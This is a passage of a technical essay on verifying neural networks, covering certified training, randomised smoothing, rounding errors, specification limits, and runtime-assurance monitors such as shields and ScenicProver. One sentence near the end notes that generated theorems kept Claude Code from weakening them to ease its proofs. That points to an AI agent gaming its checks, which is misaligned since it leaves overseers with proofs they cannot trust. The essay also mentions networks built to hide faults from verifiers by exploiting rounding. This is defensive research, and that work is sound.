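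Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems and giving no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it in two months. Nobody has proved Vibecheck or its main rivals correct. They also usually produce no proof that a small checker like Lean's could examine, so users have to trust them when they report that a property holds.

### What makes a network hard to verify

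Size matters less than several other factors in determining whether a network can be verified. VGGNet-16 has the most parameters of any network in the competition, nearly two thousand times as many as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGGNet-16 and failed to prove more than a third of the transformers' properties.

The first is the set of inputs the property covers, which for VGGNet-16 ranges from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values. If the changes are small enough, most units keep the same sign and need no splitting. The size of the search depends on the number of units whose sign can change, not the total number of units, and it grows with the size of the allowed changes. This is why the robustness proof in the ACAS Xu experiments went from seconds to hours.

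The difficulty of verification also depends on the number of inputs. With two inputs, a verifier can cut each input's range into ten parts and check 100 small boxes, inside which most units are decided. This makes the lattice networks manageable even at 67 million parameters. With 3,072 inputs, the same cuts would produce 10³⁰⁷² boxes.

Some operations are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, use attention, which involves exponentials and multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. The α,β-CROWN team made the vision transformers manageable by giving them only two or three layers and replacing one standard operation with a simpler one. The networks correctly label about 60% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and the property to be proved allows each pixel value to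 change by only 1 step out of 255.

Even two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify, as equivalent programs can. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that decided units become undecided, without changing any output. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 problems in the ReluSplitter benchmark, but PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, solved 78%.

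For language models, the proofs available by late 2026 cover much less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. It certifies that attention in the first two layers stays stable when the numbers that represent the words change very slightly. In the second layer, with changes of at most 0.001, its method certified 47.9% of the cases tried, compared with 0.2% for a standard CROWN bound. The experiments also extend to the second layer of a version with 355 million parameters. Stable attention in an early layer falls far short of guaranteeing what the model writes.

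*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead changes the model. It replaces a mechanism that handles quotation marks in a GPT-2-scale model with a short symbolic program, then proves properties of the result over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify unmodified GPT-2. A chatbot accepts far more than 1,280 prompts, and nobody has formally specified most of what people want from it.

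### Training for the proof

Certified training is a search that rewards provability as well as performance, a possibility raised in the section on computability. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on the training images. In certified training, it also computes bounds on what the network could output for any image within the chosen radius, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors that these bounds allow. The simple range method is a common choice for computing the bounds because it is fast enough to repeat at every step.

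For the two-unit network, the range method gives an upper bound of 2, and training on that bound would penalise the network although its output never exceeds 1. Training therefore pushes the network away from functions whose bounds are loose, even if they would classify images well.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with a recent method that combines both aims and checked 10,000 test images for each. These are the results for the four CIFAR-10 networks, where standard accuracy is the share of images labelled correctly and certified accuracy is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved robustness within 1,000 seconds:

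| Radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 7 layers | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | 7 layers, wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | 7 layers | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | 7 layers, wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Ordinary training easily exceeds 90% accuracy on these images, often with larger networks. So a guarantee against changes of 2 steps in 255, which a person would hardly notice, lowers accuracy by roughly ten percentage points, and one against 8 steps lowers it by more than thirty. That loss would be unacceptable in many applications, though it may be much smaller for a warning system with a simple task and few inputs.

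At radius 2/255, the wider network has a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one but may be more robust. If every unanswered image turned out to be robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. Finding out would take more computation, and the unanswered problems for all six networks already took about 35 days of running time. Kaulen points out that better training is of limited use if the resulting guarantees take too long to establish.

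### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing does not examine the network's internals, so it works on networks too large for bound propagation. It adds random noise to an image many times, has the network label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. This procedure is a new classifier, and the guarantee applies to that classifier, not to the network alone.

In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how far an image can change without changing the most common label. Suppose the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and the network gives the noisy copies the same label with probability p, which is more than a half. The label of the smoothed classifier then stays the same for every image within a distance of

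σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Moving the image by a distance r shifts the cloud of noisy copies by r. In the worst case, the images with the right label all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the shift goes straight towards the other side. Their probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above a half as long as r is less than the distance in the formula. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed distance is about 0.64. With p = 0.99 it is 1.16.

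The theorem is exact, but p has to be estimated from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993. At this confidence level, each certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. This resembles the statistical evidence that Edmonds wanted for self-organising systems, but the theorem extends it to every image within the distance, including any that an attacker picks.

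Cohen and his colleagues used this for ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 categories, and certified the correct label for 49% of test images within a straight-line distance of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. That distance allows one value to change by half its range, or all 150,528 values to change by about a third of 1/255 each. More noise allows larger distances but lowers accuracy, because it makes images harder to recognise. The network also has to run many times for every image it labels.

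### When rounding breaks a proof

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, whereas networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. Consider a network that computes

ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

for x between 0 and 1. In real arithmetic the output is x, so a verifier can prove that it is at least 0.5 whenever x is at least 0.6. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. The computer rounds x away in the first addition, and the output is always 0. The proof is correct and the running network violates the property. The order of operations matters as well: subtracting the 100 million before adding x would have preserved it, and different processors add up long sums in different orders.

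Training rarely produces such weights, but much smaller rounding errors can change the label of an image that lies close to the boundary between two labels. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched near the edge of what a verifier had declared robust and found images that the running network labelled wrongly. Dániel Zombori and colleagues then showed that an attacker who supplies the network can exploit rounding, by building networks with large weights that hid a deliberate fault from a verifier, much as in the example.

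The verifier's own arithmetic is a second source of error. Exact fractions would avoid it but are at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating point for Reluplex. They measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one in a million. They wrote that this made them more confident in the results but did not guarantee soundness.

VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 because of rounding. Earlier competitions accepted a violation even if its input was slightly outside the permitted set, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right. Now the input has to satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a margin of 0.0001, the tool that reported the violation gets its points, but its answer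 doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the fixed environment rounds too.

A verifier can allow for rounding by rounding its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, and by adding a margin for the network's own rounding errors. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for it on ordinary processors, but not on the graphics processors that the fastest tools rely on. The organisers eventually want to require every "holds" result to come with a written proof that a separate program could check. The verifier would then not need to be trusted, just as a language model need not be trusted when its proofs are checked. The checker would still need an accurate description of how the network's own hardware adds and rounds.

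## Can the task of a learned system be specified at all?

A verifier needs a property to prove, and for many of the tasks people give to neural networks, nobody can write a property that covers the whole task. The specification for the division program fits on one line, but a pedestrian detector would need a formula over pixel values that is true of every image of a pedestrian and false of every other image, and no one has such a formula.

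People often use learning because they can't specify the task. Komendantskaya explains in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) that they usually turn to it when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for computing one from the other. If they had a usable formula for "pedestrian", a program could evaluate it, and a neural network would at most save time or memory. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, who have written about verifying AI systems since 2016, add that the difficulty comes from the task rather than from neural networks, since a pedestrian detector written by hand would also lack a specification.

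### Is there nothing left to verify?

Parnas objected that a proof has no clear meaning without stated requirements, but those requirements do not have to cover the whole task. Without specifying how an aircraft should respond to its pilot, Airbus proved that its flight-control software never divides by zero. A pedestrian detector could likewise have some properties to verify, even if its whole task cannot be specified.

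A partial specification for a network can rule out wrong answers without defining the right ones. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained networks to report which faces of a die are visible in a small colour image. The opposite faces of a die are 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4, and a camera pointed at a corner sees exactly one of each pair. The network answers yes or no for each face, which gives 64 possible answers, but only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them include exactly one face from each pair. This rule excludes the other 56 without defining what a five looks like.

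The rule also accepts a network that answers 1, 2 and 3 for every image, much as the careless specification for sorting accepted an empty list. Proving that a network satisfies the rule therefore doesn't show that its answers are correct. Developers test that by counting its correct answers on labelled images that weren't used in training.

### Robustly wrong

Local robustness is popular because it requires no knowledge of the task. The same formula works for pedestrians, handwritten digits and tumours, so it specifies very little about how to recognise any of them. A network that labels every image "pedestrian" is perfectly robust. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) describes a network that estimates where the centre of a path lies in a camera image. The property to verify is that small changes to the image move the estimate only slightly, and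 a network that always placed the centre at the left edge would satisfy it.

Robustness also cannot be required at every image. A photograph of a pedestrian can be faded into one of the same road when it is empty in at most 255 steps, each changing every pixel value by at most 1 out of 255. A network robust to such changes at every image along the way would never change its label, so it would give both photographs the same one. A useful network must therefore change its label somewhere, and two nearly identical images will then rightly have different labels. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, call images near such a change "uncertain". They warn that training for robustness may considerably reduce accuracy if a dataset contains many such images.

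Verifiers therefore check robustness only near particular images. Ideally they would check it near all the images the network will receive in use, but Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. People approximate it with small regions around the examples in a dataset, so the proof does not cover an image of a pedestrian in a costume that resembles nothing in the dataset.

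"Robust" also has several definitions. Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of clothing and used a verifier to find the share of test images at which each definition held:

| Property | Ordinary training | Trained to limit the change in scores | Trained to limit it in proportion to the change in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct label keeps the highest score | 1.5% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
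| The scores change by at most a fixed amount | 0.5% | 65.8% | 100% |
| The scores change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The network in the middle column kept its scores within the limit for 65.8% of the images, but the correct label was secure for only 2.0%. The network may have misclassified some of the images to begin with, and when the top two scores are close, small changes can reverse their order. The network in the last column never satisfied the property it was trained for, yet it did best on the other two. A claim that a network is provably robust therefore means little without the exact definition of robustness.

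### Loans, incomes and fairness

People can write more informative rules when each input has a meaning. A bank might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score if everything else stays the same, a property called monotonicity. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, describes how researchers check this property with a complete verifier and retrain the network on the violations they find. But a network can satisfy the rule while giving everyone the same score or scoring everyone far too high. The rule also has no obvious counterpart for camera images, because brightening a pixel doesn't make an image more or less likely to show a pedestrian.

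Fairness has competing definitions, as Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues explain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*. Group fairness requires a model to approve the same share of applicants in each group. Individual fairness requires it to treat similar applicants similarly. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in group A have a high income, but only 40 of 100 in group B. A model that considers only income approves a share h of the applicants with high incomes and a share l of the rest. Group fairness then requires

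0.8h + 0.2l = 0.4h + 0.6l,

which simplifies to h = l. The approval rates can be equal only if income makes no difference. If the bank wants income to matter and the rates to be equal, it has to treat people with the same income differently depending on their group. A verifier can check either rule, but someone has to choose between them first, and the choice is a moral and political one.

### A car in a crosswind

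Partial specifications work best for control, because physics connects the network's inputs and outputs with what people care about. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car on a straight road 6 metres wide with a crosswind. At each time step, a sensor measures the car's position across the road, and a small network adjusts the car's sideways velocity. The specification is that the car never leaves the road, as long as the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres.

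They derive a rule for the network alone. Let s₀ be the previous sensor reading and s₁ the current one, both measured from the centre of the road. Whenever both are within 3.25 metres, the network's output c must satisfy

|c + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25.

To see why this is enough, write c = s₀ − 2s₁ + d, where d is smaller than 1.25 in size. Let p be the car's position, v its velocity, w the wind speed and e the sensor error. The next position is

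p₂ = p₁ + v₀ + c + w₂.

The readings are s₀ = p₀ + e₀ and s₁ = p₁ + e₁, and the previous step gave p₁ = p₀ + v₀ + w₁. After substitution, the positions and velocities cancel, which leaves

p₂ = (w₂ − w₁) + e₀ − 2e₁ + d.

The first three terms are at most 1, 0.25 and 0.5 in size, and the fourth is less than 1.25, so the car stays less than 3 metres from the centre. The next sensor reading is then within 3.25 metres, and the rule applies again. If the car starts at rest in the middle of the road in still air, it never leaves the road. "Less than 3 metres from the centre" works as an invariant, like the equation for the division program.

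Daggitt and colleagues proved the argument about the car in the proof assistant Agda and checked the rule about the network with the network verifier Marabou. The network receives readings scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so Marabou uses 0.90625 where an engineer would write 3.25 metres. Vehicle, the specification language they built, translates between the scaled values and the engineer's units. It also lets Agda use Marabou's result, although Agda accepts that result without checking it.

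Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy and say that Vehicle is not currently easy to apply to vision or language, which "defy clearly defined correctness criteria". The example's main limitation is the sensor. If the position comes from a satellite receiver, engineers can test the assumption that the error stays below 0.25 metres. If it comes from a camera and a second network, that assumption describes the second network's entire task, and nobody can write it as a formula over pixels.

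### Braking for a pedestrian

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry discuss an emergency braking system in which a controller brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle in camera images. They recommend first specifying how the whole car should behave, such as keeping a minimum distance from every obstacle, and then working out what that requires of the network.

This makes the task smaller. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops within 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. The network is therefore allowed to miss a pedestrian 200 metres away, or to mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist if the car brakes for both. But it still has to detect everyone within about 40 metres, plus whatever distance the car covers before the brakes respond, and no formula defines which images show a person within that distance.

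The proof also needs a model of the environment, and Seshia and his co-authors note that engineers may not know how many other road users to include. If the model lets those road users do anything physically possible, they may always have some way to cause a crash, so the verifier keeps reporting accidents that braking could not prevent. Restricting their behaviour makes the proof depend on those restrictions. Seshia and his co-authors suggest using probabilities where people can estimate them reliably and allowing any behaviour where they can't.

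Modelling the system itself is the other difficulty. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million values, and the number of possible images has more than four million digits. Some systems also keep learning in use, so a proof about their old weights no longer applies. Seshia and his co-authors prefer to vary the scene rather than individual pixels, for example by changing the colour of a car or the time of day. There are far fewer scenes than images, but a program has to turn each scene into an image, and the results cover only what that program can draw realistically.

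People can also write rules in terms of their own concepts. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) observe that safety requirements concern objects and their relations, not pixels. They propose using learned models to turn sensor data into an explicit description of the scene, which the formal rules then refer to. For example, a rule might require the car to brake if the description contains a pedestrian less than 40 metres ahead.

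Engineers can prove that a controller satisfies this rule. But if the model fails to detect a pedestrian, the rule's condition is false, and the car can drive on without violating it. The proof covers only the pedestrians in the model's description of the scene, and the evidence that this description is accurate remains statistical. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the link between observations and concepts is often incomplete in open environments. They want each report of a pedestrian to include the supporting evidence, an estimate of the uncertainty, and the conditions under which the report is reliable. When those conditions do not hold, they want the model to output "unknown".

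For more open-ended tasks, people may not agree on the concepts needed to specify them. Dolcetti and colleagues write that it is harder to define properties for models that generate text or images than for classifiers. They suggest requiring similar outputs for similar requests, or checking that an output does not plagiarise existing work. But then someone has to define "similar" and "plagiarise", or let another model judge. Even sorting a shop's customers into groups usually has no correct answer to compare the result with.

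### Why examples and losses are not specifications

Machine learning developers often treat labelled data as the specification. But a dataset determines which outputs are acceptable only for the inputs it lists, whereas a formal specification does so for every input it covers. A lookup table could store a dataset of 60,000 labelled images of handwritten digits, answer "7" to every other input, and still match the dataset perfectly. Datasets can also contain errors, and a network that correctly classifies a mislabelled image will not match its label.

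A loss function, the score that training is meant to lower, is usually an average over examples, so it can hide one very bad case. A network that is exactly right on 999 inputs and off by 10 on the last has the same average error as one that is off by 0.01 on all 1,000. Only the second satisfies a rule that no error may exceed 1.

Developers can also derive a loss from the specification, using a method called differentiable logic. For the car in the crosswind, the loss could be the amount by which |c + 2s₁ − s₀| exceeds 1.25. Without a common language, people have to write the specification separately for training, the verifier and the proof assistant, and judge informally whether the versions agree. Vehicle generates all three from one text. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the loss and the verifier's queries are equivalent in a general sense. They say that training on this loss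 still does not guarantee that the network will satisfy the specification, and that how to guarantee it is an open problem.

Training a system on a loss derived from its specification does not guarantee that the system satisfies the specification. Training lowers the loss at the inputs it tries, but the specification covers infinitely many others. The loss also hardly ever reaches zero. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem behind DL2, a well-known differentiable logic, equates satisfying the specification with a loss of exactly 0. If a rule limits a value to at most 1.25, a controller that reaches 1.2501 has a loss of only 0.0001 there, but it violates the rule.

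Flinkow and colleagues measured the gap by using the same formula for training and verification. They ran an attack that searched for violations near each test image, then gave Marabou 30 seconds per image on a random sample. QLL is their own method, and DL2 and Gödel logic are older ones:

| Rule | Loss built with | Correct labels | Attack found no violation | Proved | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
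| Clothing is never confused with footwear | DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| | QLL | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |
| One of each pair of opposite faces on a die | DL2 | 83.7% | 90.0% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| | QLL | 82.5% | 51.5% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| The correct digit keeps the highest score | Gödel logic | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| | QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

In the digit networks trained with Gödel logic, the attack missed violations near most images. It failed at 94.7% of them, but Marabou proved the rule at none and ran out of time on only 0.4%, so it found real violations near almost every image. The attack may have failed partly because it follows the slope of the loss, which can be flat in this logic wherever the rule holds, leaving no direction to search in.

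QLL has a nonzero slope everywhere. Suppose a rule has two parts, one violated by 2 and the other by 1. A method that takes the maximum of the two violations adjusts the network only for the first part. In its simplest setting, QLL uses log(e² + e¹), about 2.3, instead of 2, and divides the adjustment 73 to 27 between the two parts. The proved shares are higher, but they varied widely between training runs, and the rule about dice still failed for most images. Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments purely demonstrative, and they have no theorem establishing how low the loss must be for the rule to hold.

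Capucci and colleagues argue that logic for machine learning should treat satisfaction as a matter of degree, because it seems unreasonable to give two almost identical functions opposite verdicts. This makes sense for robustness, where people choose the limits somewhat arbitrarily, but less sense for the car, whose limit of 1.25 follows from the width of the road.

To get a proof, developers currently train a network, try to verify it, and retrain it if verification fails. This is still adaptive tuning, with a verifier in place of a tester.

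### Translating the rules of the road

Some requirements for learned systems are already written in ordinary language in traffic laws and engineering documents, and language models can translate them into temporal logic. Suppose a law says that drivers must stop for a pedestrian on a crossing. A model might write "always, if there is a pedestrian on the crossing, the car eventually stops". A car that drives straight through and stops later somewhere else satisfies this. Replacing "eventually stops" with "is stationary" would require every car to stop, even those far from the crossing. The law presumably means that the car must not enter the crossing until the pedestrian has left it.

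Published accuracy figures for translating natural language into temporal logic depend heavily on the test. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) cites earlier results of no more than about 70% on difficult cases. Its own method improved accuracy by 5.49% on average, and by 14.06% on tests that differed from the training data. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports that the best systems score almost perfectly on existing benchmarks. But those scores measure only whether the logical form is right, not whether a system can connect a phrase such as "pedestrian on the crossing" to the right things in a new setting, which is the hard part for a car with a camera.

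Some test sets are also very small. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses 15 requirements from seven real documents, so one wrong translation changes the score by almost 7 percentage points. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) has 403 reference specifications that passed a model checker, and it grades a model's specification by running it, not by its resemblance to the reference. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) attempts Virginia's driving code, whose rules have several layers and refer to one another.

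Better translation would save a lot of work, but someone would still have to check that the formula matches what people intended. Software can detect a formula that contradicts itself or that every system satisfies. Zheng and colleagues recommend running such checks, tracing each formula back to a requirement, and comparing it with how the system behaves. They regard language models as aids for writing specifications, not as authorities that can validate them.

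When a system doesn't satisfy a formula, either may be wrong, and people can't tell which from the formula alone. Working out which one is wrong is called validation. The 35 ACAS Xu networks broke a rule, and people could accept them only because they knew what the networks' advice was for.

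## Can a proved system contain a learned part that is not proved?

The proved monitor that kept the HACMS helicopter inside a set area is an example of runtime assurance, which also works for learned controllers. The monitor checks the system's behavior and switches control from the learned part to a proved fallback before the system leaves a safe region. Nobody has to verify the learned part's weights or specify its whole task. But the monitor needs accurate information about the world, which often comes from another learned part.

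### A simple controller in reserve

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture to let engineers test new control software on a running machine without endangering it. It combines an advanced, unproved controller with a simple, proved one and a monitor that chooses between them. Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight computer has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Zheng and colleagues recommend the same structure for vehicles that use large learned models.

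The monitor has to act before an accident becomes unavoidable. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 20 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The safe region therefore has to consist of recoverable states, from which the fallback could still prevent an accident if it took over immediately.

For a simple machine, engineers can calculate this region with a formula. For more complicated machines, they can look for a set of accident-free states that the machine never leaves under the fallback, or use a program that computes every state the machine could reach. As with network verifiers, the program may include states the machine cannot reach, but it must not omit any that it can.

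The monitor checks only at intervals, so it lets the learned controller continue only if every command that controller could give would leave the system recoverable at the next check. Otherwise, the fallback takes over and keeps the system recoverable. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one. Recoverability is an invariant, like the equation in the division program, and the proof needs no assumptions about the learned controller except the physical limits on its commands.

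The unproved controller can also be a person. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have had a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls it upright and pulls up. It has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented. It waits until almost the last moment, because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with normal flying.

### When the brakes take over

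Suppose a car is moving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can slow it at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The learned controller may accelerate the car at up to 2 metres per second squared.

As in the pedestrian example, the car needs 40 metres to stop from this speed. But if the monitor lets the learned controller continue, the car may accelerate until the next check. It would travel 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second, from which it needs 20.2² / (2 × 5) = 40.80 metres to stop. The fallback must therefore take over when the gap is below about 42.8 metres. At any speed v, the learned controller may continue only if

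gap ≥ 0.1v + 0.01 + (v + 0.2)² / 10.

The following run starts with a gap of 50 metres and a learned controller that does the worst it can:

| Time | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Gap required (m) | Who controls the car next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 20.0 | 50.00 | 42.81 | learned controller |
| 0.1 s | 20.2 | 47.99 | 43.65 | learned controller |
| 0.2 s | 20.4 | 45.96 | 44.49 | learned controller |
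| 0.3 s | 20.6 | 43.91 | 45.33 | fallback |

From 20.6 metres per second the car needs 42.44 metres to stop, so it stops about 1.5 metres before the obstacle. A monitor that compared the gap only with the current stopping distance would have let the learned controller continue at 0.3 seconds, because the gap was still 43.91 metres. At the next check the gap would have been 41.84 metres and the stopping distance 43.26 metres, so even if the car had started braking then, it would have hit the obstacle at about 3.8 metres per second.

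The rule is safe but not comfortable. While the car brakes, the required gap shrinks faster than the real one. At about 10 metres per second, the rule is satisfied again and the monitor returns control to the learned controller. If that controller accelerates, the fallback brakes again a tenth of a second later. Designers can prevent this by requiring a larger gap before they let the learned controller resume. This doesn't affect the proof, because the fallback can brake for longer than necessary without causing a collision with the obstacle ahead. (A car behind would be another matter, and the model doesn't include one.)

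### Shields for programs that learn by trial

The rule above has to allow for the worst command, but a monitor that checks each command before the car carries it out can be slightly less strict. If the learned controller commands the car to stay at 20 metres per second, 42.0 metres is enough. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced monitors of this kind, called "shields", in 2015 to correct the output of any program that reacts to its surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), by Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, applied them to reinforcement learning. There, a shield blocks unsafe actions by the learning program, called an agent, both during and after training.

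A computer can find the safe region without a formula for the stopping distance. Suppose the agent drives towards a wall along a row of cells. At each step it keeps its speed or changes it by 1, then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. The computer starts with every state in which the agent has not crashed. It removes the states in which every action leads to a crash or to a state it has already removed, and repeats this until nothing changes.

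| Cells to the wall | Speed | Best action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | slow to 1 and hit the wall | removed in round 1 |
| 2 | 3 | slow to 2, which leaves 0 cells | removed in round 2 |
| 5 | 4 | slow to 3, which leaves 2 cells | removed in round 3 |
| 6 | 4 | slow to 3, then 2, 1 and 0 | never removed |

The shield permits an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states. With 6 cells left at speed 4, the only such action is slowing down. If the surroundings can also act, for instance because a person may step closer, an action counts as safe only if every possible response leads to one of the remaining states. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice when that choice is unsafe.

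The designers prove that the agent never violates the safety rule in this model, however badly it has learned. They do not prove that it reaches its destination, and an agent that always stands still also satisfies the rule. If the shield always corrects the agent's mistakes, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so removing the shield after training could be dangerous.

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) objects that existing methods for verifying an agent while it learns rest on strong assumptions. Some need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, and others need the complete equations of motion or don't scale to large problems. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse delivery agent finds a shortcut that it has rarely used. The agent's model has no data on the forklifts that drive there, so it predicts that the route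 is safe, and a shield computed from that model would let the agent through.

### If the gap is wrong

The braking proof also assumes that the monitor receives the correct gap. Suppose the gap is 41 metres and the sensor reports 44. The car can still stop, but because the reported gap exceeds the required 42.8 metres, the monitor lets the learned controller accelerate. At the next check the real gap is 38.99 metres and the car needs 40.80 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 4.3 metres per second despite braking.

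If the designers know that the sensor is never off by more than 1 metre, they can repair the proof by adding 1 metre to the required gap, which becomes 43.8 metres at 20 metres per second. But if a camera and a neural network measure the gap, the network may miss the obstacle completely, and no margin can allow for that. Runtime assurance therefore still requires a specification of perception, though not of the controller's task.

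The proof also assumes that the road has enough grip for the car to brake at 5 metres per second squared. If a wet surface halved that rate, a car that started braking at the last permitted moment would hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. Engineers can measure braking on wet roads and choose a cautious value, but they have no comparable way to find the worst mistake a camera network could make.

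If the perception system outputs "unknown" when it is unsure, as Zheng and colleagues recommend, the monitor can respond by braking. This doesn't help when the system confidently overlooks an obstacle. The monitor can also use a separate, simpler sensor, such as radar. More generally, *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) recommends using learned parts only for functions that suit them and arranging the rest of the system so that failures in those parts don't spread.

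### Three sensors and a median

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) applies this advice to an emergency braking system. The car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The camera relies on machine learning and has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings.

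When both guarantees apply, the camera can't do any harm. If the real distance is 42 metres, the radar reads 41.8, the laser reads 42.3 and the camera reads 90, the median is 42.3. If the camera had read 0, the median would have been 41.8. The median of three readings always lies between any two of them or equals one of the two, so if two readings are accurate to within half a metre, the median is too. This proof about the system holds whatever its learned part outputs.

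ScenicProver divides such a system into components and gives each one a contract, which states what the component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. For the braking system, the main contracts are roughly these:

- Perception reports the distance to within a fixed error.
- The control software brakes fully whenever the reported distance is below a danger threshold that already includes this error.
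- Full braking slows the car by at least a given amount.

Vin and colleagues proved in Lean that the car keeps a safe distance if these contracts all hold. They also proved that the control software, which overrides the ordinary throttle controller as a shield would, meets its contract. They assumed that the brakes meet theirs with a probability of at least 99%, because a manufacturer could test this separately.

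In the remaining conditions, narrow vehicles and bad weather, at least one sensor has no guarantee. The researchers tested these conditions in simulation and calculated a lower bound on the probability of success. Both guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated situations, so these needed no tests and all the available computation went to the other 65%.

| System | Time spent testing | Bound from tests alone | Bound from tests and proofs | Confidence |
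|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 8 hours | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone following a wall in wind | 8 hours | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

For the braking system, 15 minutes of testing combined with the proofs gave a better bound than 8 hours of testing without them. Dividing the system up also means that if developers retrain a network, they only have to repeat the tests of the components it affects, whereas tests of the whole car would all become invalid.

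A bound of 94.59% still allows a failure in about one situation out of 18, far too many for a real car. More testing would raise the bound, but only up to 99%, because ScenicProver adds together the highest failure rates that the evidence allows for each component, and the assumption about the brakes already accounts for one percentage point.

The case study also contains no trained network. Vin and colleagues simulated the camera by adding a little random noise to the true distance, a much milder error than sometimes overlooking a vehicle, as a network can. They call both examples somewhat simplified and leave the difference between simulation and reality for future work. Luckcuck cites a field test of a robot as encouraging evidence on that difference, because a crude simulation could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs. But a simulator that reproduces faults in a robot's software may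 not reproduce the conditions that cause camera errors.

The researchers worked hard to write the braking system's proofs by hand, but Claude Code wrote the proofs for the similarly complex drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the theorems from the contracts, so Claude Code couldn't weaken the theorems to make them easier to prove.

### Certificates found by training

A fallback is only useful if there is a simple way to stay safe. A car can stop, but an aircraft must keep flying, and a walking robot that freezes mid-step falls over. Without a simple fallback, designers may prefer to prove that the learned controller is safe by itself. One way is to find a function of the system's state that serves as a certificate of safety.

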